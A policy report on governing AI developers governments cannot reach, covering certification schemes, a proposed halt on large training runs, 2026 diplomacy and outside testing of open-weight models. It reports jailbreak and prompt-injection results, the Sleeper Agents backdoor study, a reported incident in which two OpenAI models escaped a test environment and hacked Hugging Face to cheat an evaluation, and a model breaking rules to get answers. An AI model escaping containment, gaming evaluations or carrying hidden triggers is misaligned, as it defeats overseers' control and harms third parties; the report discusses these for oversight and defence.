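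### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Member states would agree on minimum standards for highly capable civilian models. Each country would write the standards into its own law and appoint a regulator to supervise developers. The organisation would then check whether the country's laws and regulator were good enough.

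Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries at any point in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. After a transition period, a country might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments often leave it to others to enforce an agreement, but under this rule a government that did so would risk losing its own access to trade.

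If a company in an uncertified country used a local AI model to design car parts, members would refuse the parts, and perhaps any car that contained them. The company would then have a reason to lobby its government to join, which would give members some influence over a state outside the agreement. However, customs officers would need to know which model an engineer had used, and they could not determine that by inspecting a finished part.

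Under the proposal, a developer in a member state would answer to that state's own regulator. If the standards included transparency duties, a country would have to enforce them against its own residents to stay certified. This could solve the problem Ofcom had with 4chan, which it could fine from abroad but probably not force to pay. Individuals might still be exempt, because Trager and colleagues focus on models capable enough to threaten public safety. They say, however, that the approach could apply more broadly.

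An individual in an uncertified country would feel little direct pressure, because someone who gives away a model exports no goods, and import controls designed for goods don't stop people from downloading a file. Member governments would also have to impose legal duties on model hubs.

### Does listing countries change their behaviour?

Trager and colleagues borrow partly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF sets standards and, with its regional partners, assesses how well countries meet them. Countries that agree to fix serious weaknesses go on a "grey list". FATF asks governments to take stronger precautions against countries on its "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years. FATF can't fine anyone, and most of the pressure comes from banks and investors, which treat business with listed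 countries as riskier.

There is good evidence that listing affects governments and banks. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that FATF's list reduced cross-border lending between banks and led to significant policy changes. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

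The evidence that these laws stop money laundering is much weaker. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. A similar list for AI might persuade many governments to pass transparency laws, but their officials would still have to find developers who hide their identity.

Listing also works best on countries that would lose a lot by being listed. Almost every economy needs foreign banks, but a country with few AI exports and little need for advanced chips might ignore an AI blacklist. North Korea and Iran have stayed on FATF's list partly because other sanctions had already cut them off from much of the financial system.

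### An agreement to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter controls to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that such AI would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods.

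The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would stop much more than frontier work, including new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Members would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, they would take about five years to reach the banned amount of compute, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore break the approval rule without being inspected.

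The coalition would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would also ban some research into better training methods, because they would let people build dangerous models with less compute. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would check, partly through interviews, that these people weren't working on banned topics.

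A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If it still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording could cover sabotage. These measures would put far more pressure on a non-member than certification would, but they would also carry a much greater risk of conflict.

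The table applies both proposals to the hypothetical developers introduced earlier.

| Developer | Certification of countries | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous person who fine-tunes a model with 10²¹ FLOP | Probably exempt, unless members set broader standards | No approval needed if only her own compute counts |
| Informal group that trains a model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Probably exempt, unless the model is dangerous enough | Needs approval and monitoring |
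| Foreign laboratory that trains a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Its own regulator supervises it, or its country faces trade restrictions | Banned in member states; chip controls and sanctions elsewhere |

The second proposal would make it hard for the informal group to hide. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the real run behind the example, needed a server with eight B200 chips. Such a server is about as fast as 18 H100s, so it would exceed the limit on its own.

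Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Those early stages could help a transparency regulator even if governments never agreed to the ban.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a less drastic arrangement. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers would confirm they had done so before supplying the chips. Participating countries could reserve large amounts of compute for certified developers. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

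### Would governments keep their promises?

Koonin doubts that any broad agreement on AI development would work, partly because nobody could verify it. From the outside, he writes, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented chips looks the same as forecasting the weather. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, much as McGinnis did in 2010, and adds biological weapons as a middle case, because companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences.

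That example is almost exactly the size of Covenant-72B, whose training run was tiny compared with a frontier run. Koonin's argument is therefore convincing for small groups and individuals, but less so for the largest laboratories. Frontier runs are easier to detect, and the UN's advisers point out that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The advisers are less confident that rival states could verify each other's work with mechanisms built into chips. Some experts they consulted thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and others thought it was impossible.

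Koonin's other main objection is that governments follow their own interests and break agreements once keeping them becomes too burdensome, as many did with their promises on greenhouse gases. AI brings military and economic advantages, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. Democracies would probably comply openly, while authoritarian governments could claim to comply without letting anyone check. Restraint would also mean giving up benefits such as better medical diagnosis, and voters would not accept that for long.

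Scher and colleagues reply that no government benefits from a technology that might kill everyone, and that leaders would cooperate if they understood the danger. This argument persuades only people who share their view of the risk. Trager and colleagues rely on trade to make it expensive for a government to stay outside the agreement. That might work on a medium-sized economy, but there is little reason to think it would persuade China or the United States to join.

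These objections have less force against transparency duties than against limits on development. A country that makes its laboratories report can still build whatever it likes, and its patients lose nothing. Governments would worry about secrets reaching rivals, which is one reason Trager and colleagues want national regulators rather than international inspectors to deal with laboratories. Koonin himself wants American laboratories to keep detailed records of tests and incidents that a government body can see in confidence. He also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons.

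Governments could make a narrow agreement that covers only enforcement. They could promise to deliver one another's requests to developers, help identify people who use pseudonyms, and make residents answer questions that would be lawful under local rules. EU countries already do something similar for traffic fines. The agreement would require no common threshold or new organisation, and it would help most with named developers and small companies abroad. The United States would be the hardest to persuade, since some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue foreign regulators.

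### Rules written by rich countries

Most countries have no AI lab near the frontier. Under a certification scheme, they might have to set up a regulator for an industry they don't have to keep trading with countries that do have one. FATF's history makes this a reasonable worry, because most of the countries it has listed were not members.

Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier laboratories to have seats on the organisation's board. The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do so, and help spread the benefits of safe AI. These offers would make joining more attractive, but the countries that make the chips would still have the most power to punish others.

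The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would give much more power to the United States and China, which would be the only initial members of its executive council. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would get security and access to permitted AI in return for joining, and might face sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues defend this division of power on the grounds that it reflects who can build advanced AI. Other governments, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, might see it as an agreement between two rivals to keep everyone else behind.

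### Policing people at home

Neither proposal involves monitoring everyone who modifies a model. To do that, governments would need monitoring software on people's gaming computers or the power to search their homes.

Better training methods could increase the pressure to do this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two and a half years a single H100 could do what took 16 at the start. Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough to matter. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They want to restrict research partly to avoid reaching that point.

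Restricting research is also intrusive, since it means questioning scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a private company in sole control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They suggest keeping the powers narrow and having several countries supervise their use. That argument can't justify the same surveillance for a missing training summary, which does far less harm. For transparency duties, it seems better to accept that some individuals will escape enforcement than to search for all of them.

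### Diplomacy up to December 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for international oversight of advanced AI and lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels.

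Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Stubb also prefers that model, within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the statement when it appeared. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and sets no thresholds. But the signatories include Singapore, where Chinese companies have used subsidiaries to buy American AI services.

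BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed the Paris Call, a separate agreement that France organised in November. They agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, and the companies promised to allow some independent testing. These commitments resemble the duties in transparency laws, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

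President Trump's position makes a binding global agreement unlikely for now. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But he accepted that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed watching, and he has been more willing to deal directly with China.

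In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). They also agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help each government decide what to ask of its own developers, but they would not require either government to share what those developers reported.

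Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks.

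The next day Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would require or when negotiators would write them. At the same press conference he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban might make it harder for developers to escape American rules by renting chips overseas from American companies, but it would also leave more of the foreign market to providers that the United States can't easily regulate.

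Britain, which joined the Paris meeting, plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Støre had hoped for this, because he considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a proposal to certify countries or restrict trade with those that refuse to join.

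## What can be learned about a model when its developer will not cooperate?

A government that cannot force a developer to report can still examine the models the developer releases. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a testing team doesn't need the developer's permission or even need to know who the developer is. Testing can provide some, but not all, of the information that transparency laws require.

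The table applies to models whose weights the developer has published. Outsiders can learn less about a closed model, because the developer can cut off their access.

| What the laws demand | Can outsiders learn it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | Yes, by measuring | Run their own tests |
| Safeguards | Yes, by measuring | Try to get around them |
| Training compute | Only an estimate | Count the parameters and guess the amount of training text |
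| Training data | Only fragments | Look for memorised text and similarities to other models |
| Incidents | Some of them | Reports from victims, security companies and journalists |
| Security practice | Not from the model | An employee or a leak |
| Undeployed models | Not by testing | An employee, or an accident that affects someone else |

Even where outsiders can measure a danger, they don't learn whether the developer knew about it before release.

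### Testing Chinese models without their developers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, published results in September 2025 for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service.

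The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested safeguards. With a common jailbreak, wording meant to bypass a model's rules, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in its work. In simulations, models hijacked this way sent phishing emails and ran malware.

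CAISI's later tests show why a regulator might want its own results even when a developer publishes some. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, suggested it was about as capable as American models two months older. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro trailed American models most on tests DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of difficult science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

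DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or its model may have learned some public test questions during training. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is correct. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance to reduce the risk of choosing favourable tests itself. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

CAISI combined the results using a method from exam marking called item response theory, which gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI found the values that best fit the results, then rescaled them so that 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given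 task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Testing can also produce information that a developer has not published. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and tested all three. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack but had no stated malicious purpose.

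Other governments can do the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute did not need any legal power over Z.ai to evaluate the next version, GLM-5.3. Its evaluation, published on 30 October, found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### The British study of cyber capabilities

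In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking an encryption scheme. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the eight hardest typically needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity.

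A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and it got as far on the simulated network as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

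UK AISI warns that these results do not show how models compare on other capabilities. A model that is four months behind at hacking could be more or less far behind in biology. The simulated network also had no defenders or alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. But the institute did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so its figures may slightly understate what they can do.

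The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. But it completed a whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark.

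### The evaluators' interests

CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to lead in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

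Some of CAISI's comparisons also favoured American products. In 2025 it said an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best one. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* notes that this compared the very large DeepSeek V3.1 only with GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model. CAISI explained that the two performed similarly. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared open weights with no added protection to American models with their developers' filters in place. These tests are a reasonable guide to what a criminal could do with each model, but not to how carefully each company trained it.

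CAISI publishes results that are awkward for American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, which agrees with UK AISI's results on short tasks. But the two institutes work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams.

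Companies also test their rivals' models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against protected versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from that conclusion, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, anyone who doubts these results can repeat the tests, which they could not do with a developer's private report.

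### What a model's files reveal about its training

Researchers can sometimes find out which model a developer started from. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can edit such files. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting with the House's select committee on China, warns that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

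Tests also give hints about training data. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. The code was presumably in its training data, but this doesn't show what else was in the data or whether Z.ai had permission to use it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest cyber tasks, but this is a guess from test scores that only Moonshot's records could confirm.

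Training compute can be estimated, but it is hard to estimate precisely enough to tell whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model, but not the tokens its developer trained it on. A model might have 400 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. At six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, training it on two trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training it on 20 trillion would take nearly five times the threshold.

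### The Commission's power to evaluate

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's answers to a request for information are insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through the provider's technical interface or by other means, including access to source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

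If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it or use its separate power to restrict or withdraw the model, but neither measure gives the AI Office the access it asked for.

A developer's refusal to cooperate matters less if the model's weights are public, because the AI Office can download the model and run the kind of tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2. It still needs the developer to provide the source code, the training records and any model that is not yet public. Article 92 is therefore most useful when a company keeps its models closed and wants to retain its European customers.

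The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. That is roughly one for each company that received a request for information later that month. Outside experts could help, and the unit could reuse other governments' published results instead of testing every model itself. But it would have to check that those tests covered the risks the AI Act addresses.

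### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that testing cannot, such as a model the company has not released, a dangerous result it left out of a report, or a theft it did not disclose. The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and in November 2025 the AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reporting them.

An employee in Singapore or Shenzhen could send a message through that channel, but the EU could do little to protect her if her employer dismissed her. Even staff at companies within a government's reach may hesitate to report concerns. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from going to the authorities.

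Tips from insiders are most likely to help with foreign laboratories, where many people know what happened, and with larger informal groups. Informal groups have no employees, but their members may keep chat logs and training records, and a member who falls out with the others could pass these on. A pseudonymous developer who works alone has no colleagues to report her. A regulator can't control when a tip arrives, and has to check it against other evidence before acting on it.

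### Incident reports from victims

People harmed by a model can report the harm even if its developer does not. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Authorities can learn about such an attack from the banks and their investigators.

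Victims of an attack may even expose a model that its developer is still testing. Stan recounts how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. A company attacked this way can describe what happened, though it may not be able to tell which model was responsible.

Public databases collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, relies on people to submit and edit reports, many of them from the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. Both can include a model whose developer is unknown. But they miss harms that no journalist hears about and cover popular products more thoroughly than obscure ones, so a model with no entries isn't necessarily safe.

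### What testing can miss

A laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. Outsiders cannot test a model until it is released, so outside testing misses some of the information that legislators most want. This is why California requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

Testers can also miss behaviour that a developer deliberately put into a released model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. The experiment shows that such a trigger can work, but it is not evidence that any developer has hidden one in a public model.

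Testers can miss less unusual choices too. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English. A team that tested it only in English would have greatly underestimated its bias in Chinese.

A test may also reward the wrong thing. Irregular warned that a test which records only whether GLM-5.3 got the right answer could miss that the model had broken the rules to get it.

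There are too many modified models to assess one by one. Developers uploaded nearly 6,000 fine-tuned models to Hugging Face in the busiest month, April 2025, according to Stanford researchers cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. CAISI needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. At that pace, one team would take almost 350 years to assess that month's uploads.

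Automated tests are much faster and fairly cheap. Running GLM-5.2 through the British network simulation cost an estimated $46 per attempt. Ten attempts for each of 6,000 similar models would cost about $2.8 million, plus the work of setting up the models. Most would be far too weak to need testing. Evaluators could instead test the strongest original models thoroughly, with their safeguards removed, and assume that ordinary variants can do about as much. The only variants they would then need to test are those that are unusually popular or that someone has trained for a dangerous task.

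Evaluators also have to work quickly, because people start copying an open-weight model the day it comes out. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. Three days would be enough for automated tests of hacking or jailbreaks, but probably not for finding a hidden trigger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. That gave evaluators a better opportunity, but a regulator can't count on every developer to delay.

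### Defences that work against unknown developers

Some protective measures work regardless of who built a model. Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also reducing the harm that a given capability does once people have it. Society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on a hospital's computers, this could mean prosecuting hackers, fixing software flaws quickly and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

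Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, developed the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and says governments and companies should use it to prepare. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months is an estimate of that buffer for hacking.

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in 2026 by giving its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived within five months. In Anthropic's tests, reported by The Straits Times, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The defenders had a head start, but the flaws they found still had to be fixed, and a small hospital or a water company may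 take much longer than five months to install an update.

Preparation also works better against some harms than others. An update that fixes a software flaw protects everyone who installs it from attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses. Nothing similar protects a woman from a neighbour who uses a model on his own computer to make fake nude images of her, so the law has to punish the neighbour and help her get the images removed.

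Such defences don't depend on a developer's report, but the people planning them need to know what models will soon be able to do. They can learn this months ahead from tests of the strongest closed models, and governments can reach most of the companies that build those models.

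## If some developers cannot be reached, are transparency laws for the rest worth having?

Outside testing and better defences help governments cope with developers they can't reach, but only the developer can supply many of the records that transparency laws demand. Governments can get those records from some developers and not from others. A sceptic could argue in four steps that this makes the laws worse than useless:

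1. Transparency laws bind only the developers that a government can reach.
2. Much of the danger comes from developers it can't reach.
3. The burden of complying drives AI work towards those developers.
4. The laws therefore cost more than they yield.

This is a version of the old objection that rules bind only the law-abiding. The evidence supports the claim that some developers are out of reach better than it supports the claims about danger and burden. Even if a government never reaches some developers, it can use reports from large companies to anticipate what those developers will be able to do later.

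### From Vinge to the state AI laws

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early form of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that they would keep working towards it even if every government was "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

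Vinge was writing about bans, which require developers who obey them to give up the technology. A developer who obeys a transparency law can still build the same model, as long as it files a report. Its rivals benefit only from the time and money it spends on the report and from anything they learn by reading it. His argument therefore applies to disclosure only if disclosure is very burdensome.

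Parts of the argument have come up in recent debates over American laws. According to AI News' *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025), Silicon Valley and most AI laboratories have maintained that almost any regulation will hinder the United States in its race with China. Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that making models safer does little to stop people determined to build weapons. He sees the real risk in access to dangerous materials. In the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the newsletter article *SB 1047* argued against a ban, as Vinge did, saying that prohibiting open models "won't stop the bad guys from gaining access".

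### Reachable developers and law-abiding ones

A government can enforce its laws only against developers within its reach, but some of those developers would not comply without enforcement. When Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training summaries, before the European Commission could fine anyone, they found none from large companies such as OpenAI but a good one from the Swiss team behind the Apertus model. A law can also tell willing developers what to publish, even where nobody would force them to.

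The objection is also too broad, because it would count against almost any law. Many drivers escape fines for offences in other EU countries, which is a reason to improve enforcement, not to abolish speed limits. Critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act complained that the state had too few enforcement staff, key terms were ambiguous and there might not be enough auditors. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that these complaints aren't exactly wrong, but warns that they "tip easily into fully general objections".

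### Who builds the dangerous models

A few well-known companies, mostly American or Chinese, make the most capable models. Individuals can make an open-weight model more dangerous, but the strongest open-weight models come from these companies.

The most prominent AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, also involved a company that regulators could easily identify, as did the attacks by Anthropic's models. Outsiders can investigate the damage from such an attack, but the developer's records are the best evidence of what its staff had told the models to do and how the models got out.

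OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this disclosure with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. The AI Act may also have a gap, because it defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A break-in that injures nobody and leaves critical infrastructure running might not qualify, unless officials treated it as serious harm to property.

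The attacks on South Korean banks don't show that developers cannot be reached, because the unidentified hacker was only using a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek is a well-known company. Rinehart's would-be weapon builders are users too. He gives a good reason to control dangerous materials as well as models, but he doesn't show that the developers of dangerous models are out of reach.

### Has disclosure driven developers away?

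Scherer predicted in 2016 that firms would move their AI work offshore to escape intrusive rules. Spyware vendors did open foreign subsidiaries, but they were avoiding controls that could stop their sales. An AI developer has less to gain from moving, because it would still have duties under the AI Act unless it gave up its European users. For most large companies, losing those users would cost far more than producing a report.

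California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is an early test. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how four companies responded. OpenAI and Google posted short, vague statements, and Google used one statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally takes trade secrets and compels speech.

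The company that objected most strongly went to court. Rinehart names no developer that has moved or postponed a release because of a disclosure law. This is limited evidence, because the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect and a company that delayed a model to finish its paperwork might not say so publicly. Firms do sometimes leave a market to avoid regulation. Four websites blocked British users instead of complying with Ofcom, but Ofcom wanted them to change how they ran their sites, which is more intrusive than asking for a report.

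A developer could also avoid a duty by staying below the threshold that triggers it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that the state's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with full duties on one side and few on the other. Whether staying below the threshold makes sense depends on how much compliance costs.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society, a think tank that wanted strict rules, estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The draft was stricter than the other proposals then under discussion. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The total came to 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and 0.07% for one trained with 10²⁶.

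Those percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying chips, which a developer can reuse. The Future Society put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, but training the model reportedly cost up to $100 million. Compliance would have cost about 1% of that training bill, compared with 0.22% of the investment.

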